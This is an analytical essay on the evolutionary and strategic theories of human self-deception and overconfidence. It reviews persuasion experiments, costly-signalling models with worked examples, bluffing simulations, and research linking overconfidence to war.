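Von Hippel and Trivers wrote in their article that nobody had examined whether people deceive themselves more when trying to deceive others. Researchers already knew that confident people make a good impression. But as van der Weele and Schwardmann point out in *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser*, those people might be con artists who know exactly how good they are.

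Schwardmann and van der Weele tested the theory at a laboratory in Munich in *Deception and self-deception* (2019). The 288 participants had ten minutes to solve 15 puzzles from an intelligence test, and the best two in each group of four earned €2. Nobody learned the results until the end. The researchers then told half of the participants that they could earn €15 later by convincing "employers" in brief face-to-face interviews that they had done well. The other half did not yet know about the interviews.

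Next, everyone privately stated their chance of being in the top two of their group. The payment rule rewarded honesty. A computer drew a percentage at random, and if it was higher than the participant's stated chance, the participant had that percentage chance of winning €3. Otherwise, the participant won €3 only if they were in the top two. If someone believed their chance was 60% but said 70%, and the computer drew 65%, they would miss a 65% chance of winning and be left with one they believed was 60%.

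Exactly half of the participants were in the top two, so accurate beliefs would have averaged 50%. The next table also includes a follow-up experiment with 400 new participants.

| Experiment | Average belief, expecting to persuade | Average belief, control group | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 288 people | 62.0% | 57.8% | 4.2 points (0.01 to 8.4) |
| Follow-up, 400 people | 60.8% | 54.4% | 6.4 points (1.8 to 10.9) |

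The first result was no longer statistically significant once one control-group answer, a stated chance of 5%, was left out. The follow-up is much better evidence.

The bet gave people little reason to avoid a small exaggeration. If the computer was equally likely to draw any percentage, someone who overstated their chance by 4 points lost about a quarter of a cent on average. This makes it harder to be sure the stated beliefs were sincere. But the control group faced the same rule, so a general liking for betting on oneself cannot explain the difference between the groups. Schwardmann and van der Weele also looked for signs that people were trying to seem consistent to the experimenter, feel less guilty about lying or enjoy looking forward to a good result, but found none.

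Control participants also overrated their chances, by 7.8 points in the first experiment and 4.4 in the follow-up. The prospect of persuading someone therefore accounts for about a third of the other group's overconfidence in the first experiment and about three-fifths in the follow-up. A supporter of Trivers could say the rest arises because people are so used to having an audience that they flatter themselves even without one, but other explanations of overconfidence could account for it equally well.

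The change also happened within minutes. If selection is responsible, it seems to have favoured an ability to become more confident when there is someone to persuade, rather than the fixed bias in Johnson and Fowler's model. This should do less harm than a fixed bias, because a person could be more realistic when alone.

### Did confidence help in the interviews?

Schwardmann and van der Weele randomly varied contestants' confidence to test whether it was persuasive. Before the interviews in the first experiment, each contestant saw a coloured ball that gave good or bad news about their test performance and was right three times out of four. By chance, some contestants therefore became more confident than others who had done equally well. The contestants then privately stated their chances again.

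The control group now acted as the employers. Each contestant said only one sentence, giving the percentage chance that they had finished in the top two, and the employer had a few seconds to study their face and posture. Employers could win €10 by judging accurately, and contestants won €15 if a randomly chosen employer ranked them in the top two.

In the main version, with 96 contestants, good news raised an employer's estimate of a contestant's chances by an average of 5.7 percentage points, after allowing for whether the contestant was actually in the top two. Each extra point of private confidence raised the estimate by 0.32 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.57. Part of this effect came from confident contestants stating higher numbers, but among contestants who stated the same number, each extra point of private confidence still raised the estimate by 0.29 points,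 presumably because something in their voice or manner made the claim more believable.

That last result is the closest to what Trivers predicted. Conscious exaggeration seems to have worked as well, though. Among people with the same private confidence, each extra point they claimed went with an estimate 0.28 points higher. Someone who raised his claim by 10 points without believing it would gain 2.8 points by this measure, while someone who also believed it would gain 5.7. (The researchers did not assign the claims at random, so the benefit of exaggerating is less certain than the benefit of confidence.)

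The benefit of self-deception itself was probably small. Expecting the interviews raised confidence by 4.2 points. If each point raised an employer's estimate by 0.32 points, the total gain would be about 1.3 points out of 100. This could decide a close competition for a place in the top two, but it would rarely get a poor candidate there. The calculation assumes that self-deceived confidence is as persuasive as confidence based on good news, which gave contestants a real reason to think well of themselves.

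In a third of the sessions, employers first took a three-minute lesson on signs of lying, such as fidgeting and fast breathing. Schwardmann and van der Weele expected sincere confidence to matter more to these employers. Instead, the employers seemed to ignore confidence and were fairly good at picking out the top performers. By chance, however, very few contestants in these sessions received misleading news, which made it hard to separate the effect of confidence from that of performance. These sessions therefore don't show whether self-deception works better against a more watchful audience.

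*Strategically Delusional* (Soldà et al., 2020) found similar effects in another experiment. Participants were more likely to overestimate their performance when they expected to persuade others. When they could look for information about how they had done, they searched in ways that tended to produce good news. The resulting confidence made them more persuasive.

### Choosing what to find out

Trivers co-authored one of the experimental studies. In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) asked people to persuade others about a fictional man named Mark. *Living a Lie*, an article in Scientific American, reports that the 306 online participants had to write a speech about him for a bonus that depended on how persuasive it was. The researchers asked some of them to make Mark seem likeable, some to make him seem unlikeable and the rest to describe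 him as they found him.

Participants learned about Mark from a series of short videos and could stop after any of them. For some, the series began with him behaving well, for example by returning a lost wallet, and ended with him behaving badly, for example by punching a friend. Others saw the bad behaviour first. People whose speeches had to make Mark likeable stopped sooner if the good videos came first. They also came to like him more, and other participants found their speeches more convincing. Similarly, people who had to make him unlikeable stopped sooner if the bad videos came first, came to like him less, and gave speeches that others found more convincing.

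Smith and colleagues conclude that people convinced themselves and were more persuasive as a result. But a writer who knew he was being one-sided might also stop watching once he had enough useful material, as a defence lawyer does not go looking for evidence against her client. He might then like Mark because he had mostly seen Mark behave well, and his speech might be persuasive because it contained more good deeds rather than because he believed it.

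The speeches were also written, so readers could not see a nervous face or hear a hesitant voice. The experiment therefore shows how people may come to believe what they want others to believe, but does not test the mechanism Trivers proposed in 1976.

Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They paid some people to write messages persuading others to support or oppose a social policy, and paid others only to summarise the arguments on one side. Someone writing a summary has nobody to deceive, so if summarising changes people's beliefs and actions as much as persuading does, people may just be responding to the arguments they have been thinking about. Zhang and Rand give their conclusion in the title of the published paper, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* (2025).

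Their criticism applies less easily to the Munich experiments, where people became more confident before they had written or said anything. Contestants might have started rehearsing reasons to think they had done well, but they would speak only one sentence, and it had no room for reasons.

Debating competitions randomly assign speakers to one side of a motion. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, found that experienced debaters shifted their beliefs about the facts towards the side they had to defend and became more confident in that side's position. The effects were smaller than in laboratory experiments, but they persisted after debaters had heard an hour of arguments from both sides. They also persisted when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger, which makes it less likely that the shifts were just careless answers to questions with little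 money at stake. However, debaters spend their preparation time looking for arguments for their own side, and that alone could have changed their minds.

### Do overconfident people gain status?

Persuading people once might matter less than gaining lasting respect and influence in a group. In *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012) reported six studies of overconfidence and status. In the first three, overconfidence led to higher status in both short-lived and longer-lasting groups, whether the researchers measured people's existing overconfidence or changed it experimentally. The fourth examined the behaviour that made overconfident people seem competent. The last two found that wanting status makes people more overconfident. For example, participants prompted to think about gaining status rated themselves higher on skills that bring status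 in business.

These studies support two parts of Trivers's theory: wanting to impress others makes people rate themselves more highly, and confident people impress others. They are weaker evidence that believing an exaggeration makes it more convincing, since a group may respond to a confident manner whether or not the person is sincere. Unless people bet on their accuracy, their high self-ratings may also include some boasting.

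In *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, Lamba and Nityananda (2014) studied students outside the laboratory and compared each student's actual ability with the student's own estimate and other people's. Observers overrated overconfident students and underrated underconfident ones. Luck could produce some of this pattern without any deception. Suppose a class expects two of its students to score 65 in an exam, and the two students expect the same. If one has a bad day and scores 55, he will look overconfident and his classmates will seem to have overrated him. If the other has a good day and scores 75, he will look underconfident and underrated.

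If, as Schwardmann and van der Weele report, observers also gave overconfident students higher estimates to begin with, luck cannot be the whole explanation. But an outgoing student might both think well of himself and seem clever to others, even if neither opinion caused the other.

Following people over time helps a little with this problem. The survey of high school boys' mental health and ability also measured their popularity. According to Scientific American, boys who were overconfident about sport became more popular over the two years, while those overconfident about their intelligence did not. The researchers suggested that sport may matter more to teenage boys. That is plausible, but the result would be stronger evidence if they had predicted which kind of overconfidence would help.

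### From status to descendants

None of these experiments measured reproductive success, so Ronay and colleagues combine the finding that overconfidence raises status with a study of 33 non-industrial societies, in which men of higher status had greater reproductive success. They infer that overconfidence probably helped our ancestors to reproduce.

The effect of overconfidence on number of children, by way of status, could be very small. If overconfidence correlates 0.2 with status, status correlates 0.2 with number of children, and overconfidence affects reproduction only through status, then overconfidence will correlate 0.04 with number of children. Even slight harm from bad decisions could cancel out an effect that small. The effect through status may also be weaker than the two findings suggest. A man who gains status by only seeming to be a good hunter doesn't have the extra meat that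 lets a good hunter feed more children.

Ronay and colleagues say that features of ancestral life limited overconfidence, and that modern organisations make it harder to limit. If so, experiments in which strangers meet for a few seconds probably overstate how much self-deception helped in the small groups where it would have evolved.

Their theory could also explain why men tend to be more overconfident than women. Men can potentially father far more children than a woman can bear, so their reproductive success varies more. A sultan of Morocco, Moulay Ismail, reportedly fathered 888 children, while many men had none. A risky way of gaining status could therefore have benefited men more. Ronay and colleagues add that women may be more overconfident than men in the areas where women compete most, and suggest physical attractiveness as an example. As possible support, they cite a finding that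 women's ratings of their own attractiveness correlated less with other people's ratings of them (0.29) than men's did (0.53). But the correlation could be low without women being overconfident on average, for example if half of them overrated themselves and half underrated themselves.

A more basic objection is that self-deception may be a by-product of other mental abilities. Van Leeuwen defends this view in *Spandrels of Self-Deception*, though he does not completely rule out a weaker claim about adaptation than Trivers's. Blood is red because of the molecule that carries oxygen, and nobody supposes that selection favoured the colour. Similarly, people may reason their way to convenient conclusions because they have desires, limited attention and skill at constructing arguments, all of which are useful for other reasons. If so, the chance to earn €15 by impressing an employer would make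 them more confident even if self-deception had never helped their ancestors persuade anyone.

If self-deception evolved to hide lies, people should deceive themselves more when their listeners can see their faces and question them than when they make the same claim in an anonymous note. If self-deception is only a by-product of something else, there is no particular reason to expect this pattern.

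## Why do others not simply discount confident claims?

Trivers's hypothesis requires listeners to keep trusting confident people, but selection also acts on listeners. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, give the example of fireflies. Females of one genus copy the mating flash of another and eat the males that respond, so selection favours males that can spot the fake. Customers who hire any builder who sounds confident have a similar problem. If overconfidence is common, customers who discount confident claims should hire better builders, and builders should gain nothing by overrating themselves.

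However, discounting alone does not remove the advantage of exaggerating. Suppose every builder overstates his punctuality by 20 percentage points and customers have learned to subtract 20. If a builder who finishes 60% of his jobs on time claims 80%, customers correctly infer 60%. If he claimed 60%, they would assume 40%, and he would lose work.

But each builder would then do better to overstate by 30 points, and customers would learn to subtract 30. If nothing stopped this, every builder would claim to be perfect and customers would learn nothing from the claims. Moore and Bazerman (2023), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe a similar "arms race" among politicians, who have reason to display more confidence than their rivals. A theory in which confidence persuades people therefore has to explain what limits the exaggeration.

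### When listeners learn the truth

The risk of exposure may limit overconfidence. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, asked people to judge a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident. At first the confident witness seemed more credible. According to The Psychologist, participants then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, and found the unconfident one more credible.

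MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people rely on confidence only until they have evidence of a person's *calibration*, meaning how well her confidence predicts whether she is right. People may take time to learn to judge others this way. According to *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredit poorly calibrated informants, but children of five and six do not.

Other research suggests that overconfident people lose little status when they are found out. In three studies published in 2013, Kennedy, Anderson and Moore found that people who displayed confidence gained status in groups. Even after the other members learned how these people had really performed, they gave them at least as much status as people who had judged themselves accurately.

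Tenney and colleagues thought the difference might be due to how people express confidence. The witnesses had stated theirs in words, whereas people in groups mostly convey it through posture and tone of voice. A listener can check "I did better than most people" against a test score, but someone who just speaks loudly makes no specific claim and so can deny having made one.

In one experiment, 444 people chose a partner for a task that involved reading emotions from faces. One candidate was confident and the other cautious. Some participants read the candidates' predictions of their own scores, while others watched videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds, either sprawling and speaking boldly or hunching and speaking softly. Everyone then learned that both candidates had scored below average. In a later experiment, 536 people watched silent gestures. The researchers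 told some of them that the candidates were doing the emotion test, and told the rest that the candidates were rating products.

| How the candidates showed confidence | Chose the confident one before seeing scores | Chose the confident one afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Written prediction | 68% | 40% |
| Posture and voice | 69% | 67% |
| Gestures, supposedly during the test | 83% | 47% |
| The same gestures, supposedly while rating products | 77% | 63% |

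Confident body language therefore did not protect candidates once viewers could connect it to the test. The first experiment gave similar results with female candidates.

The ratings behind the first two rows show that listeners did not penalise the confident candidate more for boasting in writing than for just looking confident. He ended up at 2.8 on a six-point scale either way. The difference between the rows came from the cautious candidate, who scored 3.2 if he had correctly predicted a poor result and 2.5 if he had merely looked timid. Listeners seem to have rewarded him for predicting his own result accurately.

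These results help explain how overconfident people keep their reputations after failing, but not why listeners take a bold posture as evidence of ability. If bold people were no more able than timid ones, selection should have favoured listeners who ignored posture.

### Confidence as a peacock's tail

Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, argue that listeners pay attention to confidence because it indicates ability. They see overconfidence as a *costly signal*, a display that others can trust because it is too damaging for the less able to fake. The classic example, from the biologists Amotz and Avishag Zahavi, is the peacock's tail. A large tail makes it harder to escape from predators, so only a healthy bird can survive with one.

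An overconfident person's equivalent of a heavy tail is the risk of bad decisions. Dawson and de Meza compare a novice driver and a near-expert who both rate themselves ten out of ten. The novice is much more likely to crash. They add that able people also gain more from a good reputation, because confidence may win someone a job but ability determines how far he advances.

A simple example, which is not Dawson and de Meza's own, shows why the able would need to overrate themselves. Suppose people have an ability of either 6 or 10, and a reputation for high ability is worth 4. Other people can tell from someone's manner how able he thinks he is. If his ability is *q* and he believes it is *s*, his bad decisions cost him

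0.16(*s* − *q*)².

If people of ability 10 judged themselves accurately, a person of ability 6 could also believe he was a 10. He would lose 2.56 through bad decisions but gain 4 in reputation, so listeners could not trust a self-belief of 10. If he believed he was an 11, he would lose 4 through bad decisions, which would cancel the gain and leave him no reason to do it. A person of ability 10 who believes he is an 11 loses only 0.16, and listeners can safely conclude that his ability is 10.

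Listeners in this example correctly discount 11 to 10, but overconfidence still survives. An able person with an accurate self-view would look like a less able person who was overrating himself. In a University of Bath article about the research, de Meza says that others discount self-beliefs, but that "unless you are overconfident, you will be underestimated".

With only two levels of ability, the less able have accurate beliefs. But if ability can take any value from 6 upwards, and each extra point of reputation is worth 1, everyone except the least able has to exaggerate to stand out from the people just below. The same formula for harm then gives the following stable pattern.

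| Real ability | Self-belief | Loss from bad decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 8.9 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 10.3 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 11.6 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 12.8 | 1.22 |

Listeners who know this pattern of overconfidence can work out everyone's ability exactly. If someone of ability 10 accurately believed his ability was 10, they would infer that it was about 7.7. His accuracy would spare him a loss of 1.22, but he would give up reputation worth 2.26.

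If the able gain more from a good reputation, as Dawson and de Meza argue, the signal is more reliable, but overconfidence can be unnecessary. In the example with two abilities, suppose a good reputation is worth only 2 to the less able, because employers soon find them out. Believing 10 would leave them 2.56 worse off before counting that gain, so they would not do it, and the able could hold accurate beliefs and still get full credit. Overconfidence has a role only where the less able would otherwise benefit from imitating the able.

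### Loss aversion as a hidden brake

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, discourages risk, while overconfidence encourages it, so it seems odd that selection would favour both. Zhang treated optimism as a remedy for too much caution. Dawson and de Meza reverse this and treat caution as a way to limit the damage from overconfidence. People display their confidence but keep their caution to themselves, so the caution does not spoil the impression they make.

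If loss aversion prevented all the harm from overconfidence, anyone could safely hold a high opinion of themselves, and listeners would learn nothing from their confidence. Dawson and de Meza say in *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* that this does not happen because people would need a different, finely judged level of caution for courtship, trading and every other activity.

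That depends on the form overconfidence takes. Someone who thinks his odds of success are twice what they are, and weighs losses twice as heavily as equal gains, accepts the same win-or-lose gambles as an accurate person who is indifferent to risk. For example, at an even chance of winning or losing £100, he thinks he will win two times out of three, but the one loss bothers him as much as the two wins please him. One level of caution would therefore offset overconfidence that multiplied the odds equally in every activity, but it would not be enough if people were more overconfident in some activities than in others, or if a choice involved no possible loss.

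Loss aversion can also make signalling more harmful to the able, because it reduces the harm that overconfidence does to their imitators. If it prevents three-quarters of the harm in the example with two abilities, the formula becomes 0.04(*s* − *q*)². The less able could then profitably imitate any self-belief below 16. To stand out, the able would have to believe their ability was 16, and would lose 1.44 instead of 0.16.

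Dawson and de Meza conclude that people do better with the combination of biases than without it, and that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was wrong to advise people to get rid of both. They are right about a single able person in this example. If he alone became accurate and lost his caution, listeners would underrate him. If he kept believing 16 but lost his caution, he would lose 5.76 through bad decisions, which is more than his reputation is worth. The biases persist in the example because nobody can safely give them up alone, even though a whole population of accurate people who could trust one another's self-beliefs would avoid the harm altogether.

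Loss aversion may be less universal than this account needs. Lejarraga, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues note in *The attention–aversion gap* that evidence is accumulating against the assumption that it is a basic regularity of behaviour. In the three experiments of *Economic decision biases and fundamental motivations* (2012), thoughts of mating eliminated loss aversion in men, while thoughts of self-protection increased it in both sexes. So people can apparently adjust their caution to the situation to some extent, which makes it less clear why they could not adjust it well enough to cancel the harm from overconfidence.

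### Are abler people more overconfident?

In the table of abilities above, overconfidence rises with ability. A 1999 study by the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger is usually taken to show the reverse, because the lowest scorers on its tests of humour, grammar and logic overestimated themselves the most. Dawson and de Meza reply that luck exaggerates this pattern, since a person who has a bad day gets a low score and looks overconfident.

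Dawson and de Meza reanalysed a replication of the study with several thousand participants. Grouping people by the scores they forecast removes the problem of unlucky scores, but it could also make people who happen to forecast high scores look overconfident. They say they treated randomness in scores and in forecasts equally. They found that people who expected higher scores performed better and were also more overconfident.

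The first part of this result supports the idea that listeners can learn something from confidence. The second part is weaker evidence for signalling, because it could arise even if overconfidence were unrelated to ability. Suppose half of all people have an ability of 6 and half 10, and half of each group overrate themselves by 4. Those who rate themselves highest, at 14, are all able and overconfident, while those who rate themselves lowest, at 6, are all less able and accurate. People with higher expectations are thus both more able and more overconfident, although able people are no more likely than others to overrate themselves.

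In the second experiment by Benoît and colleagues, which also sorted students by practice score, the top students judged their chances accurately and the middling students were overconfident. This result does not fit Dawson and de Meza's theory well, but it does not refute it, because practice scores also depend partly on luck. A more direct test would measure ability repeatedly, to average out the luck, and then check whether the same self-belief does less damage to more able people.

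Dawson also suggests why men tend to be more overconfident than women. He argues that men chose partners largely by visible signs of fertility, while women looked for status, commitment and the ability to acquire resources. These qualities are harder to see, so men had more need to signal them.

Ronay and colleagues predicted the same difference from the greater variation in men's reproductive success, so the difference alone cannot show which theory is right. The theories do seem to make different predictions about physical attractiveness. Ronay and colleagues think women may be more overconfident than men about it, but if overconfidence exists to signal hidden qualities, both sexes have little reason to be overconfident about something others can see. Dawson's argument also concerns only courtship. Allies and employers care about hidden qualities in women as well as men, which should make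 the difference smaller.

### Would a costly act do as well?

A costly signal need not involve a false belief. Suppose a good builder finishes 90% of his jobs on time and a poor one finishes 60%. If a builder promises to pay the customer 10 whenever he is late, the promise costs the good builder 1 per job on average and the poor builder 4. If the promise brings in extra work worth 3 per job, only the good builder will make it. Both builders know exactly how reliable they are, and the customer can tell them apart by who makes the promise.

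The promise also affects only that job, while an inflated self-belief may lead the builder into mistakes at home, on the road and in a fight. Dawson and de Meza's theory therefore works best where such acts are impractical, for example when strangers meet briefly and can't enforce a promise. Our ancestors, however, often lived among people who could watch them hunt or climb for years. A man of ability 10 could show his ability by knowingly attempting something slightly too hard for him.

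The theory still needs something like Trivers's assumption that people cannot easily fake sincerity. If a person of ability 6 could act as though he believed it was 11 while privately basing his decisions on 6, he would get the reputation without the bad decisions. *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias* (Burks, Carpenter and colleagues, 2010) compared explanations for people's overconfident claims about their ability. A wish to impress others best fitted the evidence, but the paper acknowledges that this could reflect biased judgement, deliberate lying or both.

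Dawson and de Meza call the overconfidence that serves as a signal "hardwired", but in the Munich experiments people became more confident within minutes of learning that they would have to persuade someone. If they could become realistic again just as quickly, self-deception would be safer for them but less useful as a costly signal, because listeners would have no good reason to trust confidence that carries little risk.

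### Bluffing and overconfidence together

In the network simulations by Li and colleagues, belief and display are separate, so each can evolve without the other. A player claims a prize when

own ability + own overconfidence > rival's ability + rival's bluff − *δ*.

Li and colleagues describe *δ* as the group's general inclination towards conflict. It also works as a discount, because everyone subtracts it from their rivals' apparent strength.

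Suppose Ann has an ability of 0.5, overrates herself by 0.2 and bluffs by 0.4, so she thinks her ability is 0.7 and it looks like 0.9 to Ben. Ben has an ability of 0.6, also overrates himself by 0.2 and does not bluff, so he thinks his ability is 0.8 and it looks like 0.6 to Ann. If neither discounts what they see, Ann claims the prize and Ben stays away, so Ann gets it without a fight even though she is weaker. If Ben discounts Ann's apparent ability by 0.2, she looks like 0.7 to him, so he claims the prize too and wins the fight. The group may then punish Ann by reducing her overconfidence and her bluff.

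When Li and colleagues ran the simulation without punishment or a discount, the players who bluffed least disappeared first. Under these rules, bluffing has no drawback because it scares off rivals without drawing the bluffer into extra fights. Once nearly everyone bluffed heavily, the more overconfident players began to do better. Players who judged their own strength accurately would have been giving way to many rivals they could beat. Overconfidence made up for this by acting as a crude discount on other players' bluffs. Players who could learn to subtract the usual bluff directly would not have needed it.

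Bluffing always evolved to a higher level than overconfidence, so players looked stronger than they believed they were. This is not evidence against Trivers, because the model lets players bluff convincingly whatever they believe. Bluffing was also harder to eliminate. Under the conditions that nearly eliminated overconfidence, bluffing fell to a minimum as the prize became more valuable when players had 4 neighbours, but it stayed higher when they had 8 or 16.

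Only players who lost fights could be exposed, so those who were punished were weaker on average than those who escaped punishment. The harm from exaggerating therefore fell mainly on the less able, as Dawson and de Meza's theory requires, and more able players ended up both bluffing more and being more overconfident. A strong display was thus some evidence of ability, although the players had no way to use it.

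Tenney and colleagues found that people who convey confidence through their manner usually escape blame. If so, real groups may punish exposed bluffers less reliably than Li and colleagues' simulated groups do. In the simulations, the likelihood of punishment mattered less than how often players fought. Making punishment more likely reduced both biases only slightly, while a higher *δ*, which led to more fights and so exposed more bluffers, reduced them much more.

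## Does overconfidence pay in war?

A general who misjudges his army's strength can lose the army in a day, yet both sides often go into battle expecting to win. Wrangham (1999), in *Is military incompetence adaptive?*, proposed that this overconfidence persists because it makes victory more likely. If overconfidence is an advantage even in war, where mistakes do the most obvious harm, it seems more likely to be an advantage elsewhere.

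### Why states fight at all

Political scientists call war a puzzle because both sides would usually do better to agree on terms that reflect their relative strength. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100, and fighting would cost each of them 10. The northern state has a 60% chance of winning all the land. War is then worth 50 on average to the north and 30 to the south, so both would prefer any deal that gives the north between 50 and 70.

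If the north thinks its chance is 75% and the south thinks its own is 60%, the north will insist on at least 65 and the south on at least 50. No division of the land can satisfy both, so they fight. But if only the north is overconfident and puts its chance at 70%, it will refuse anything below 60 and a deal is still possible. Overconfidence can improve a state's terms when its rival judges the odds correctly, and lead to war when the rival is overconfident too.

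In the RSIS commentary *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023), Dominic Johnson cites Stephen Van Evera's conclusion that some false optimism about relative power preceded every major war since 1740. This is weaker evidence of a bias than it seems, because even if states judged their strength correctly on average, wars would break out mainly when both sides happened to be too hopeful. Johnson's recent example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but he notes that many outside observers also expected a quick Russian victory. They had no reason to overestimate Russia, so part of Russia's mistake may have been ordinary misjudgement.

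A better test would include crises that ended peacefully. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) cites case studies in which leaders' confidence during a crisis was related to whether war followed. This relationship does not show that confident leaders gained anything.

### Raids and battles

Wrangham separates raids, in which only one side can assess the other, from battles, in which both can. Raiders seem to judge their chances accurately and suffer few losses. In battles, a commonly reported problem is that both sides wrongly expect to win. Wrangham doubts that abnormal individuals or the limits of human reasoning can explain this.

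He offers two explanations. The *Performance Enhancement hypothesis* is that illusions suppress negative thoughts and feelings, so soldiers fight better. The *Opponent-Deception hypothesis* is that illusions help an army bluff, because soldiers who believe they will win are more convincing.

Soldiers creeping up on a sleeping camp have nobody to bluff, but steady nerves would still help them. Attackers should therefore have illusions in both raids and battles if illusions exist to improve fighting, but only in battles if they exist to support bluffing.

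Johnson, Wrangham and Rosen (2002) tested this prediction with data from the US Historical Evaluation Research Organisation, mainly on the Second World War and the Arab-Israeli wars. According to Johnson and MacKay's (2015) summary in *Fight the power*, attackers were more likely to win raids than staged battles, even after allowing for force size and other factors. Johnson, Wrangham and Rosen concluded that the evidence favoured deception over performance, but did not rule out other explanations.

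Victories are only indirect evidence of what commanders believed. Suppose the chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and commanders attack whenever they think it is above 50%. Commanders who judge their chances accurately will win 75% of their attacks. Those who overrate their chances by 20 percentage points will also attack when the real chance is between 30% and 50%, so they will win only 65% of their attacks. If commanders overrated their chances in battles but not in raids, that would produce the pattern in the data.

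Raiders may also win more often simply because their victims are unprepared, and allowing for the size of the forces does not remove that advantage. If surprise adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning, up to a maximum of 100%, commanders who judge their chances accurately, including the effect of surprise, will win 82% of their raids and 75% of their battles.

Data sets of battles also leave out the most successful bluffs, because when an army retreats at the sight of a confident enemy, there is no battle to record. To find out whether bluffing is advantageous, researchers would have to include confrontations in which one side backed down.

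### A war game over diamonds

In 2006 Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues reported an experiment in which about 200 people played national leaders in a dispute over diamonds. Before the game, each player predicted their rank among all the players. On average, they expected to finish well above the middle.

The more overconfident players were more likely to attack without provocation, and Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman later cited this result as evidence that overconfidence helps to cause war. The players' confidence does not seem to have helped them, since those who expected to do best tended to do worst.

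Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. Players with more testosterone also had higher expectations when the researchers looked at men and women together, but the researchers found no such relationship among men alone or women alone. The difference between the sexes could therefore have come from testosterone or from anything else that differs between men and women, including upbringing.

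The experiment shows that overconfidence can accompany aggression without bringing success. It is less informative about evolution, because losing the game did players no physical harm. Planning to attack may also have made some players confident, rather than confidence leading them to attack.

### Fifty states on a grid

Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman simulated wars between states on a grid of 30 by 30 provinces, divided at the start among 50 states. Each state has a *confidence factor* and multiplies its own resources by this number when it decides whether to attack. In that decision, a state with 10 units of resources and a factor of 2 acts as if it had 20. About half the states start with factors above 1, and the rest with factors below 1. Rivals always see a state's true strength, so overconfidence cannot work as a bluff.

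In each round, a state collects one unit of resources from each of its provinces, then considers attacking the neighbour it is most likely to beat. It attacks if it estimates that it is the stronger side, and so has more than a 50% chance of winning. Actual resources and luck decide the war, and the winner takes one province from the loser. Provinces become independent if an enemy captures their state's capital or cuts them off from it, but they keep the old state's confidence factor.

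Overconfident states usually took over in the simulations, even though the extra wars they started were all against stronger neighbours. Johnson and colleagues ran the main simulation 200 times. They also ran 162 combinations of settings, such as map size and number of states, 50 times each. The median final confidence factor was above 1 in every combination and averaged about 1.6, but states with extremely high factors did badly.

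One reason is that overconfident states fight more wars, which gives them more chances to grow. Suppose 32 states each fight five wars with an even chance of winning each one. On average, they gain no territory, but about one of them will win all five wars. That state may be larger than any neighbour that stayed at peace, and its extra territory provides resources for the next war. Johnson and colleagues call this the *lottery effect*, because fighting more wars is like buying more lottery tickets.

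Overconfident states also benefit from joint attacks that nobody planned. Suppose a state with 12 units of resources has two neighbours with 10 each. If one neighbour attacks alone, it will probably lose. If both attack at once, the victim can send only 6 units against each, so both attackers will probably win. An overconfident state attacks more often, so it joins more of these attacks.

An accurate state could in principle allow for this. The states in the simulation estimate their chances without considering whether others will join in, so even an unbiased state can underestimate its chance of victory. In those cases, a state that overrates its own strength may come closer to the true odds of winning. (The omission can also work the other way, because a third state may attack the attacker.)

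### How cautious the rule is

The benefit of overconfidence depends on how large an advantage in strength states require before they attack. A common rule of thumb among strategists is that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. A state that judges its strength accurately and follows this rule will not attack a neighbour half as strong, although it would probably win. If it overrated its strength by 50%, it would think it was three times as strong and attack.

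When Johnson and colleagues made states willing to attack at worse than even odds, the simulation favoured underconfidence. Suppose each state is willing to attack neighbours up to twice its own estimated strength. A state that judges its strength accurately will then start many wars it is likely to lose, while one that thinks it has half its real strength will attack only weaker neighbours.

As in the two-person contest, a false belief helps by making up for an overly cautious decision rule, and a state with accurate beliefs and a bolder rule would start the same wars. Johnson and colleagues argue that overconfidence is better than pure aggression, which ignores the odds, and simpler than deliberate risk-taking, which requires a lot of accurate information. But the bolder rule also takes account of the odds and is no more complicated than overconfidence. The simulation did not let states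 with different rules compete, so it cannot show that overconfidence works better than a bolder rule.

The result also depends on states losing little by fighting. In the main simulation, and in all 162 combinations of settings, the only loss from a war is the province that the defeated state gives up. Johnson and colleagues then made each side, whether it won or lost, also lose resources equal to a share of what the other side committed. If one state sends 10 units, the other sends 8 and the share is a quarter, the first loses 2 units and the second loses 2.5. As these losses rose, the typical confidence of the surviving states fell.

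Weak states in the simulation cannot join forces to defend themselves, although joint attacks can happen without any agreement. Johnson and colleagues accept that defensive alliances could reduce the advantage of overconfidence, but say such alliances are hard to form because each member would rather leave the fighting to others. The omission is still important, because one conqueror ended up with the whole map in most runs of the simulation, and states have often allied against an especially threatening conqueror, as they did against Germany in the Second World War.

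### Do surviving states show anything about genes?

A new state in the simulation copies its parent's confidence factor exactly, so no new accurate state ever appears on a map full of overconfident ones. Johnson and colleagues show that overconfident states can win a war of elimination, but they do not show that overconfidence is evolutionarily stable.

Conquest also spreads confidence differently from how people spread genes. When a simulated state takes a province, the winner's confidence factor then applies there. A real conqueror may leave the people of the province alive, with the same genes as before. Johnson and colleagues suggest that an ideology could act like a gene, with states as the organisms that carry it. Overconfidence could then spread even if it destroyed many of the states that had it. That is possible, but it would be a theory about political culture, and human psychology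 might not change at all.

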